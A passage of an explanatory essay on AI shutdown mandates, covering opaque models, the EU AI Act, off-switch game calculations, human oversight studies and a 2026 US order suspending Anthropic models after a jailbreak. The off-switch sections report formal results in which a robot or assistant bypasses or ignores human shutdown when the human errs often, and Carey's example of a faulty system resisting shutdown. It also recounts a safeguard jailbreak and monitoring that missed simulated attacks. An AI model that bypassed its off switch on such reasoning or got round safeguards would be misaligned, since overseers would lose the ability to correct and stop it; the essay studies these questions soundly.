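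Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the paper claims a stronger estimate than the one Lean verified, and elsewhere the paper and the Lean code use different arguments. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

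The Lean version is therefore good evidence that the theorem is true, if someone has confirmed that its formal statement matches the original problem. It is much weaker evidence for the paper's individual steps, which other mathematicians may want to reuse. It also can't establish that a result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean had verified just one of them.

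To judge the manuscripts without a Lean version, readers need to know how often the model produces false proofs. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders see only the attempts that OpenAI considered successful.

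### Trusting a record without a reason

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They use these drugs because careful studies show they help. London thinks doctors should judge an opaque model the same way, by testing it thoroughly for a specific task.

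Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, a system scored the images and marked suspicious areas, but radiologists still made the final decision. Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and that radiologists had 44 per cent fewer readings to do.

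Detecting more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. But results published in 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Establishing these results did not require explaining how the system scored images.

Unlike the drugs in London's comparison, the pneumonia network had been tested only on old records. Researchers test a drug by giving it to some patients and not others, so they see what happens when doctors use it. A randomised trial of the network could have exposed the error, but asthma patients might have died first.

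Weather forecasters can build a record much more safely, because they can check every forecast against the actual weather within days. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its traditional one, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. The centre reported that the AI model outperformed the traditional one on many measures, by up to 20 per cent.

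An AI model with a good record may still fail in conditions absent from its training data. In 2025, Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained an AI weather model after removing all the stronger tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) from its training data. Its general forecasts were about as accurate as before, but it failed on category 5 storms, forecasting them as too weak. The researchers found this weakness, which average accuracy would have hidden, by deliberately testing the rare case that mattered most.

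### The interpretable alternative

In a 2019 paper on high-stakes decisions, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, are often as accurate as opaque ones. This is especially likely when the data is made up of meaningful measures such as age or blood pressure. She would therefore forbid opaque models for some important decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

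One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, the program that scores defendants for American courts. It is opaque because its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues produced a model consisting of a few rules about age, sex and previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. A defendant can see and challenge the rules of such a model, though it isn't necessarily fair.

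The pneumonia data supports her argument too. Caruana and colleagues later built an interpretable model that showed how each factor, and some pairs of factors, changed a patient's risk. Its AUC was about 0.86, slightly higher than a random forest's, a common opaque method. Doctors could see the asthma pattern on a graph and remove it without rebuilding the model.

Rudin's argument is weaker for images, where the raw data is millions of pixels that mean nothing on their own. Researchers, including Rudin's group, have built more interpretable image models, but nobody has a short list of rules for telling a patient's sex from a retina. The argument hardly applies to the Navier–Stokes problem, because no simpler proof was available.

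Reading a model also doesn't tell people whether an unfamiliar pattern is true. Doctors rejected the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but a real discovery might also contradict what experts know. If a readable model had ranked halicin highly because of an odd feature of the molecule, a chemist might well have dismissed it, and the experiment would still have been necessary to test the prediction.

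Rudin's rule is a sensible starting point for decisions about people, since looking for an interpretable model first takes only some extra work. If no interpretable model performs as well, London's standard is reasonable as long as the tests go beyond average accuracy on familiar data. They should cover outside sites, different groups of people, rare conditions and, where it is safe, what happens when people act on the predictions. A hospital could apply this to its billing model by having auditors check a random sample of claims, including some the model didn't flag, because auditors who checked only flagged claims would never find the ones it missed.

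## Whether a shutdown rule conflicts with opaque systems

A hospital may have good reason to use a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. A lawyer could still argue that a shutdown mandate forbids it:

- The law requires an institution to shut down an AI system that humans cannot control.
- People control a system only if they understand why it does what it does.
- The most valuable AI systems find patterns that nobody understands.
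- Therefore the law requires institutions to shut down the most valuable AI systems.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. This version of the argument is a reconstruction, because nobody seems to have published it in full. The Public Voice invited comments on its draft guidelines two weeks before their release in 2018, but no published comment appears to mention the conflict.

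David Weinberger, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, comes closest. In *Alien knowledge* (2017), he observed that machines can be more accurate than people while "thinking" in ways people can't follow. *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We’ll Never Understand* (Clark, 2017) quotes his remark that "'alien' doesn't mean 'wrong'". According to Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions*, Weinberger thinks that simplifying a deep-learning system until people can understand it would remove the complexity that makes it useful. In an excerpt from his book, introduced in Berkman Klein Center's *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding* (2019), he accepts that people must therefore stop insisting on always understanding their world.

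Weinberger defends the premise about valuable systems, which is true of some systems but not others, since a model that people can read sometimes does just as well. But giving up on understanding a system doesn't mean giving up control of it, and Weinberger doesn't seem to think it does. In KMWorld's *Humans in Loops, Flows, and Dialogues*, he calls keeping a human in the loop "often a good idea". The conflict therefore depends on the premise that control requires understanding.

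### Understanding without a switch, and a switch without understanding

The part of control that matters most to a shutdown mandate is the ability to stop a system. Understanding the system is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, since the table includes systems that people can stop but don't understand (bottom-left cell) and systems that they understand but can't stop (top-right cell).

| | People can stop it | People cannot stop it |
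|---|---|---|
| **People understand it** | A traffic light on a timer | The Morris worm of 1988 |
| **People do not understand it** | A protein-structure predictor on one laboratory's server | A large model whose weights anyone can download |

Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Nobody can fully trace how such a program arrives at a particular shape, but biologists can still compare its predictions with shapes measured in the laboratory and decide which proteins to use it on. They can also switch the program off if it runs only on their own server.

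In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program called a worm. He had written it and knew how it worked, but it spread much faster than he expected and disabled thousands of machines. A friend posted instructions for stopping it, but they reached few people in time.

People can lose the ability to shut down a system while their understanding of it stays the same. DeepMind could have withdrawn AlphaFold 2 until it published the code and weights in 2021. After that, nobody could recall every copy, although biologists understood its predictions no less than before.

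The premise is partly true, because understanding a system can help people regain control of it. Computer scientists took the Morris worm apart within days and told administrators how to block it. For this reason, a legislature might reasonably fund research into how models work. But it shouldn't treat that research as a substitute for an off switch, or ban every system that researchers haven't yet explained.

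### How much understanding EU law demands

The premise has more support in European law than in the American bills. The stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act is the last item in a list. Once the article applies, suppliers of high-risk systems must also enable the people overseeing them to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance (point a);
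- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output (point b);
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available (point c);
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output (point d).

The list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and no item on it mentions the reasons for an output. Suppose a bank uses an opaque credit-scoring system. A loan officer has the understanding that point (a) requires if she knows that the scores are unreliable for people who recently moved to the country and can spot a sudden jump in refusals. She can interpret a score of 80, as point (c) requires, if she knows that about 80 in 100 applicants with that score repay their loans. Doctors similarly understand the effects and risks of drugs such as lithium without fully knowing how they work.

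Recital 72, part of the Act's introductory text, is more demanding, because under it high-risk systems should be designed so that the organisations using them can understand how the system works. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals impose no duties of their own, and "how the system works" could refer to its general method. A regulator could also read "interpret" in point (c) as requiring reasons. That reading seems strained, since the drafters mention interpretation tools only as an example of something to take into account.

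If a regulator adopted the strict reading, an opaque system might breach Article 14 and be taken off the market. But the authorities would be acting against a design fault, and the system could still be fully under control. Lawmakers listed the stop button separately from the points on understanding, so a supplier has to provide both.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relied on certain high-risk systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank, for example, would have to tell a rejected applicant how it used their credit score and what else it considered. The right covers systems that are high-risk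 because of their use, except those in critical infrastructure. It would not normally cover cancer-screening software, which EU law regulates as a medical device.

What the bank should say is less clear if it simply follows the score. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar right under data protection law in February 2025, after a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that a person is entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied, and that providing a complex formula isn't enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A bank can often work that out for an opaque model by changing one input at a time and running the model again.

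A stricter duty to explain could easily make matters worse. In a statement published by US Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Rudin warns that after-the-fact explanations are often unfaithful to the opaque model they describe, particularly in medical imaging. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, call such explanations "fool's gold". They would prefer that lawmakers openly accept that an interpretable system may be less accurate. A false explanation is especially dangerous when someone is deciding whether to stop a system, because it can make an alarming output look reasonable.

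### When the supervisor makes mistakes

A better argument against shutdown mandates is that someone with a working off switch still has to know when to use it. If people cannot judge a system's outputs, they may let it run when it is doing harm or stop it when it is doing good. This argument does not assume that control requires understanding.

The off-switch game can show how much this matters. In the earlier example, a robot considered an action worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yielded 2 on average, and waiting for the human's decision yielded 6, because the human always decided correctly. Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting yields

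0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

| Human error rate | Waiting yields | Acting at once yields |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Once the human's error rate exceeds 0.4, the probability that the action is bad, the robot serves the human better by ignoring the off switch. More generally, if the action is good with probability p and the human's error rate is e, waiting yields 10(p − e) and acting yields 10(2p − 1), so waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p. The human must be wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted without waiting. If the robot is right 95 per cent of the time, the human must be wrong less than 5 per cent of the time, which is a difficult standard for someone supervising a system that outperforms experts.

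Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge how well it is driving.

A constant error rate is probably too pessimistic for adults, who tend to notice large mistakes. In one version of the game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a more erratic human. If β is 10, the human misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 27 per cent of the time, but one worth +50 or −50 less than 1 per cent of the time. The lower error rate for large stakes depends on the human seeing how much is at stake, which an opaque output may conceal. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any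 pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Higher stakes also change what the robot should do when its supervisor is unreliable. Suppose a bad action yields −100 instead of −10, and the human's error rate e is again constant. Acting at once now yields 6 − 40 = −34, and waiting yields 6 − 46e, which is positive only if e is below about 0.13. If e is higher, the robot does best to switch itself off, which yields 0. Human incompetence is therefore a reason to bypass the off switch only when a bad action does limited harm, and a reason not to run the system when the harm could be severe.

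### When the supervisor lacks information

A supervisor who reasons perfectly can still be missing a fact. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Andrew Garber and colleagues give the example of a person who wants an AI assistant to help delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has obtained code and knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and neither side knows what the other knows.

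| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the code fails safely) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks for permission. On version 1.0, running the code would yield −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it would yield +2, so the person agrees. The average over all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

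The assistant and the person do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is new, so the person refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other plan does as well, even though this one has the assistant bypass a perfectly rational person half the time.

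The result depends on the assistant being unable to describe the code. If it could, the person would make the right choice in every case, for an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant would lose nothing by asking. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other side can make all the decisions. An opaque system may be unable to pass on what it has observed, because it may have combined hundreds of faint signs that no person could use.

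A law that required developers to disclose a little more about their systems might not make those systems more likely to defer to people. Garber and colleagues construct games in which, under the best plan, the assistant defers less after the person receives more information or the two gain a limited way to communicate. But these games assume that the assistant and the person have the same goals, and the risk that they don't is a main reason for having an off switch.

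### How well people overrule AI

In experiments where an AI is more accurate than people, involving a person often makes the results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

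People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, and 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The outcome depended heavily on which was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both results with the same experimental design and an AI of the same accuracy:

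| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

These figures fit the condition from the off-switch game. The AI was wrong 27 per cent of the time in both tasks. People were wrong 45 per cent of the time about the reviews, which is too often for their judgement to help, and only 19 per cent of the time about the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

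Later work mostly points the same way. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI still did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements allowed this comparison. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

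On the other hand, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall loss or gain among studies from 2022 and 2023. The same paper describes a 2021 study in which people with AI did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike those the AI was trained on, even though a human supervisor ought to be most useful in such cases.

The experiments may underrate what people could do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only 10 had told participants the right answers. Where people received AI explanations without learning the right answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Where people received both, the combination seemed to do better (g = 0.3), though the range of plausible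 values included zero. None of the studies varied this feedback deliberately, so other differences between them might explain the pattern. Still, supervisors could plausibly learn when to distrust an opaque system by seeing how its outputs turn out.

This evidence is a good reason not to make people approve every output of a system that is more accurate than they are. Article 14 doesn't require such approval, since point (d) gives overseers only the ability to override. The evidence is much less relevant to the power to shut a system down, because the participants judged individual outputs and were not asked to decide whether the whole system had become too unreliable to use.

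### A confident system can be wrong

A system that obeys only people who are more reliable than it is would have to rely on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. The condition that e must be less than 1 − p therefore doesn't clearly justify such a system.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage a programming error can do. In its example, a system can choose a safe action, which gains the human 1, or a risky one, which is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 50. Only the human knows which outcome the risky action would have, and recommends an action accordingly. One system in ten has a plus sign in its code where there should be a minus sign, so it calculates the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. It also ignores an instruction to shut down, because nothing the human does can lead it to calculate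 that the action is harmful. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases. That is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the human could gain even if every other case went perfectly.

Carey then changes the system so that it shuts down on command, whatever it calculates. The human can now ask for the safe action and stop any system that disobeys. In 90 per cent of cases the result is worth 1, and in the rest it is worth 0, for an average of 0.9. The benefit disappears again if the faulty system can bypass the point where the command takes effect. Carey concludes that theorems about well-designed systems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

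A supervisor who is wrong 20 per cent of the time should usually leave a system alone if it is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If a fault raises the system's error rate to 50 per cent, the supervisor becomes much the better judge, but the system may still report that it is 95 per cent sure. The supervisor therefore needs evidence about the system's reliability that doesn't come from the system itself.

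That evidence doesn't have to explain the system's behaviour. As Perez notes, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from. Even the Universal Guidelines rely partly on outcomes. They include a right to have a human make the final determination, but The Public Voice concedes in the memorandum that a human can't step in before each decision a self-driving car makes. It asks instead for a human to assess the outcome after the system fails.

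### A stopping rule for a cancer-screening tool

A system's record is often easier to judge than any one of its outputs. A radiologist may not know whether an opaque tool is right about a particular shadow on an X-ray, but can use biopsy results to count how often the tool has been wrong.

Suppose a breast-screening programme uses such a tool to mark suspicious X-rays. A radiologist also reads every image without seeing the tool's marks, and a biopsy determines whether a suspicious area is cancer. The programme confirms about 120 cancers a month. In a trial that counted misses the same way, the tool failed to mark 10 per cent of cancers, so the programme expects it to miss about 12 a month.

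The number will vary by chance even if the tool hasn't changed. The standard deviation is √(120 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 3.3. Before it starts using the tool, the programme adopts this rule:

- With 17 misses or fewer in a month, it carries on.
- With 18 to 21, it looks for a cause, such as new equipment.
- With 22 or more, it suspends the tool.

The limit of 22 is about three standard deviations above the expected 12. An unchanged tool would reach it in about 0.4 per cent of months, or roughly once in twenty years.

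Suppose the manufacturer updates the software in the X-ray machines. The images look the same to the radiologists, but the tool starts missing 20 per cent of cancers, or 24 a month. The programme has a 71 per cent chance of suspending the tool after the first month and a 92 per cent chance of suspending it by the end of the second. A second radiologist then reads each image instead until the tool passes a new trial. The programme can suspend and retest the tool without anyone knowing why it was missing cancers.

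A slower decline is harder to catch. If the miss rate settles at 15 per cent, the tool will reach the monthly limit in fewer than one month in five. The programme could add a limit of 97 misses over six months, again about three standard deviations above normal. After six months at 15 per cent, the tool would have a nearly nine in ten chance of exceeding this limit.

The rule works only if the radiologist keeps reading the images independently. If the programme dropped that reading to save money, it would learn of many misses only when women developed symptoms, perhaps a year or more later. A law could treat such independent checks as part of the shutdown capability, because without them the programme would lack timely evidence that it should turn the system off.

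The total number of misses can also hide a failure that affects only some patients. Suppose one ethnic group accounts for six of the 120 monthly cancers. If the miss rate doubled only in that group, its misses would rise from about 0.6 to 1.2 a month, and the programme might need over a year to distinguish the increase from chance. In its memorandum, The Public Voice similarly warns that objective outcomes alone are not enough to evaluate a system, because people must also judge whether its effects are fair.

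### What survives of the objection

The original conflict disappears if a statute defines control as the ability to direct and stop a system. The screening tool was always under control in this sense, even while it was missing cancers, so a duty to shut down systems only when control is lost would never have applied to it. The programme would have suspended it because it was unsafe, as the AI Act will require of organisations that use high-risk systems.

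A problem remains with systems whose results nobody can check in time. The screening programme sees 120 similar cases a month and finds out the outcome of most within weeks. A government that followed an opaque model's advice on pension reform would have only one case, and might wait thirty years for the result. Officials could switch the model off at any time, but they would have no error rate on which to base that decision.

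Banning such a model would be excessive, because its proposals may still be useful to people who can test them another way, but the government should not let it carry out its proposals unsupervised. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) describes a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about an algorithm built by someone with different aims. A regulator in that position has reason to be stricter when the algorithm's mistakes would be hard to reverse. A good record is also weak evidence about a system that might behave differently when it detects a test.

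The objection is also right that stopping a useful system does harm, which a legislature could easily overlook. At the detection rates in the Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, a programme that screened 20,000 women a month and suspended its tool needlessly would find about 28 fewer cancers that month. Even a tool that has deteriorated may be better than none. The limit in a stopping rule should therefore depend on both how far the system's performance has fallen and how well people can do the work without it.

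## Who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence

A screening programme can suspend its own tool at any time, but anyone who wants to shut down another organisation's AI system needs legal authority and usually has less evidence. The US government was in this position in June 2026, and it used a law that Congress had written for other purposes.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests appearing to seek help with a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, to use in defending computer systems.

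Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

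CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed online.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

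In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

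Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested could reproduce the code for exploiting one. If so, the shutdown prevented very little, because an attacker could have used a different model. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and that the government disclosed no specific security finding, so outsiders can't compare the two sides' evidence.

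On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

The concern with both models was misuse, and nobody had lost control of either. The case is still relevant to shutdown mandates because a government took a frontier model offline within hours. When Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, he complained that officials had "awkwardly" relied on an export law (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). His bill would probably not have helped those officials, because it requires a covered incident and excludes structured testing, which is probably how Amazon found the jailbreak.

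### A power without a standard

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal basis plausible but uncertain. US export rules cover information as well as goods, and treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without the public consultation required for a new rule. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

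Export controls apply most clearly to model weights, but ordinary users of a hosted model never receive them. The controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software, although the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would extend them to it. The department could argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. But to justify cutting off every foreign user, it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the fact in dispute.

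The government therefore had the power to restrict a model but no standard for using it. The export rules don't specify how dangerous a model must be, how strong the evidence must be, or what a company must do to have the order lifted. Officials also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The Pentagon was in a separate dispute with Anthropic at the time, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set standards and a process.

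A government can also get a company to comply without issuing an order. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, though it objected. An informal request is in one respect worse than a letter, because the company has no decision to challenge in court.

### Four questions, four decision-makers

Perez proposes four questions for any rule about stopping a system: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. In June, only the first had a clear answer, because Anthropic could cut off access. The table applies the questions to four possible decision-makers.

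| Decision-maker | What it can stop | Source of authority | Evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Its own servers and accounts | Ownership and contracts | Its logs and monitoring | Its engineers |
| Regulator | Whatever it can order others to stop | A statute | Reports, inspections and data it can demand | Officials and their advisers |
| Court | Whatever the parties before it control | Its power to grant injunctions | What the parties present | A judge, with expert witnesses |
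| Outside evaluator | Usually nothing | A contract, or a law that requires evaluation | Its own tests | Independent specialists |

The company that runs a model is the obvious first choice to order a shutdown, because it has the logs, can act within minutes, and can often suspend one account instead of the whole service. Organisations that use agents can also have their own switches. For example, Salesforce's MuleSoft has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that targets the resources agents need, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

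A company loses money when it shuts down its own AI system, and it may not notice that it has lost control. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. Axios reports that the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Because Anthropic specially designed these attacks, the figures don't measure how much ordinary misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

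A regulator loses no sales when it orders a shutdown, and it can act before a court has heard the case. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. Even so, it was the last of the main aviation regulators to act, grounding the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after China on 11 March and European regulators on 12 March. The US regulator had certified the aircraft, and an agency may be slow to stop something it has approved. An AI agency that tests models before release could have the same problem.

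Regulators can also shut down more than the evidence justifies. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the injunction covered only the first order. By Perez's account, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI regulator that halted every model built like a faulty one would risk the same mistake, and an injunction against its first order might not prevent a second.

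Courts are more independent than regulators and hear both sides. They can move fast when someone brings them a well-prepared case, as they did when they authorised takedowns of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). But a court can't act until someone detects the threat and files a claim. US courts also refuse a preliminary injunction when irreparable harm is merely possible. A 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe might be a good reason to stop an AI system, but it would probably fail that test. Courts are therefore better at reviewing emergency orders than at issuing them.

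In June, an outside evaluator could have helped most with the disputed facts by testing whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that third-party assessment should guide any government power to block a model. Evaluators can also find problems that a company misses. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

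A vulnerability alone does not justify a shutdown. Someone has to weigh the danger against the harm of an outage, and voters can't remove an evaluator who gets this wrong. Evaluators also depend on companies for access. Perez proposes giving evaluators and the authorities an enforceable right to the evidence that a shutdown requires.

A law should use the company, a regulator, independent technical experts and a court, because their strengths differ. The company would have to act first. If it did not, a regulator could issue an order and would have to obtain an independent technical opinion within, say, three days. A court could then use that opinion to review the order. In June, the opinion would have been due by the Monday after the letter.

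### When is a stop worth its cost?

Whoever decides has to compare the danger with the harm an outage would do. Suppose a system will cause a loss L with probability p if nobody stops it, and that stopping it does harm C and prevents the loss with probability q.

Leaving the system on costs pL on average. Stopping it costs C, plus (1 − q)pL for the cases in which the stop fails. Stopping is cheaper if

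C + (1 − q)pL < pL, which simplifies to p > C/(qL).

In a hypothetical case, an outage costs $20 million a day for seven days, so C is $140 million. The possible loss is $10 billion and the stop has an even chance of working, so qL is $5 billion. The threshold is therefore 140/5,000, or 2.8 per cent. If the probability of harm is 5 per cent, leaving the system on costs $500 million on average and stopping it costs $390 million. At 1 per cent, leaving it on costs $100 million and stopping it costs $190 million.

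| Illustrative case, with L at $10 billion | Outage cost per day | Chance the stop works | Threshold after seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $20 million | 0.5 | 2.8% |
| Only one customer's account suspended | $0.2 million | 0.3 | 0.05% |
| Many copies running elsewhere | $20 million | 0.1 | 14% |
| Hospitals and power grids depend on the system | $200 million | 0.5 | 28% |
| The same, with tested fallbacks | $40 million | 0.5 | 5.6% |

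A shutdown is much harder to justify when people depend on the system. If stopping it cost $1 billion a day, the threshold would be 140 per cent, so a shutdown would cost more than it saved even if the harm were certain. A company could exploit this by encouraging hospitals to rely on its model so heavily that no official would dare switch it off. Requiring fallbacks to be in place before an emergency keeps the threshold low, and is probably the most useful thing a law can do for whoever has to decide.

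*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what officials need to know before issuing an order: where the incident originates, which measure will halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to verify that it worked. The least disruptive measure is not always the best, because it may also be less likely to work.

The average benefit of a stop is qpL − C. In the example, if the probability of harm is 5 per cent, suspending one account saves about $149 million and a full shutdown saves $110 million. At 20 per cent, suspending the account saves about $599 million and a full shutdown saves $860 million. The full shutdown becomes the better choice at about 7 per cent. If they have time, officials could therefore suspend the account first and move to a full shutdown if the evidence of danger grows stronger.

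The calculation also helps to explain the June dispute, which was at least as much about q as about the probability of harm. On Anthropic's account, attackers could get the same help from other models, so q, the chance that withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent an attack, was very low. If q were 0.01 in the basic example, the threshold would again be 140 per cent, and the order would make no sense even if an attack were certain. On the government's account, q was much higher.

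The formula misleads if officials treat its result as precise. There is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate p, and two experts might estimate it at 1 per cent and 10 per cent, on either side of the threshold. If the possible loss L is very large, say $10 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.0028 per cent, and almost any rumour would justify a shutdown. A statute should therefore require specific evidence of danger as well as a calculation that favours shutdown.

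The harm from an outage is uncertain too. Most hospitals might manage for a week while one loses several patients, and an average in dollars doesn't show this. The people harmed by the outage are often not the people the shutdown protects, so the result can be unfair even if the total benefit exceeds the total harm.

The formula also assumes that the only options are stopping now and never stopping. Waiting an hour for a test result may be sensible if the danger is days away, but if it could be minutes away, it is often better to stop briefly than to debate at length. A one-day stop in the basic example costs $20 million, which lowers the threshold to 0.4 per cent if investigators can find and remove the danger within that day.

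### Objections to a public shutdown power

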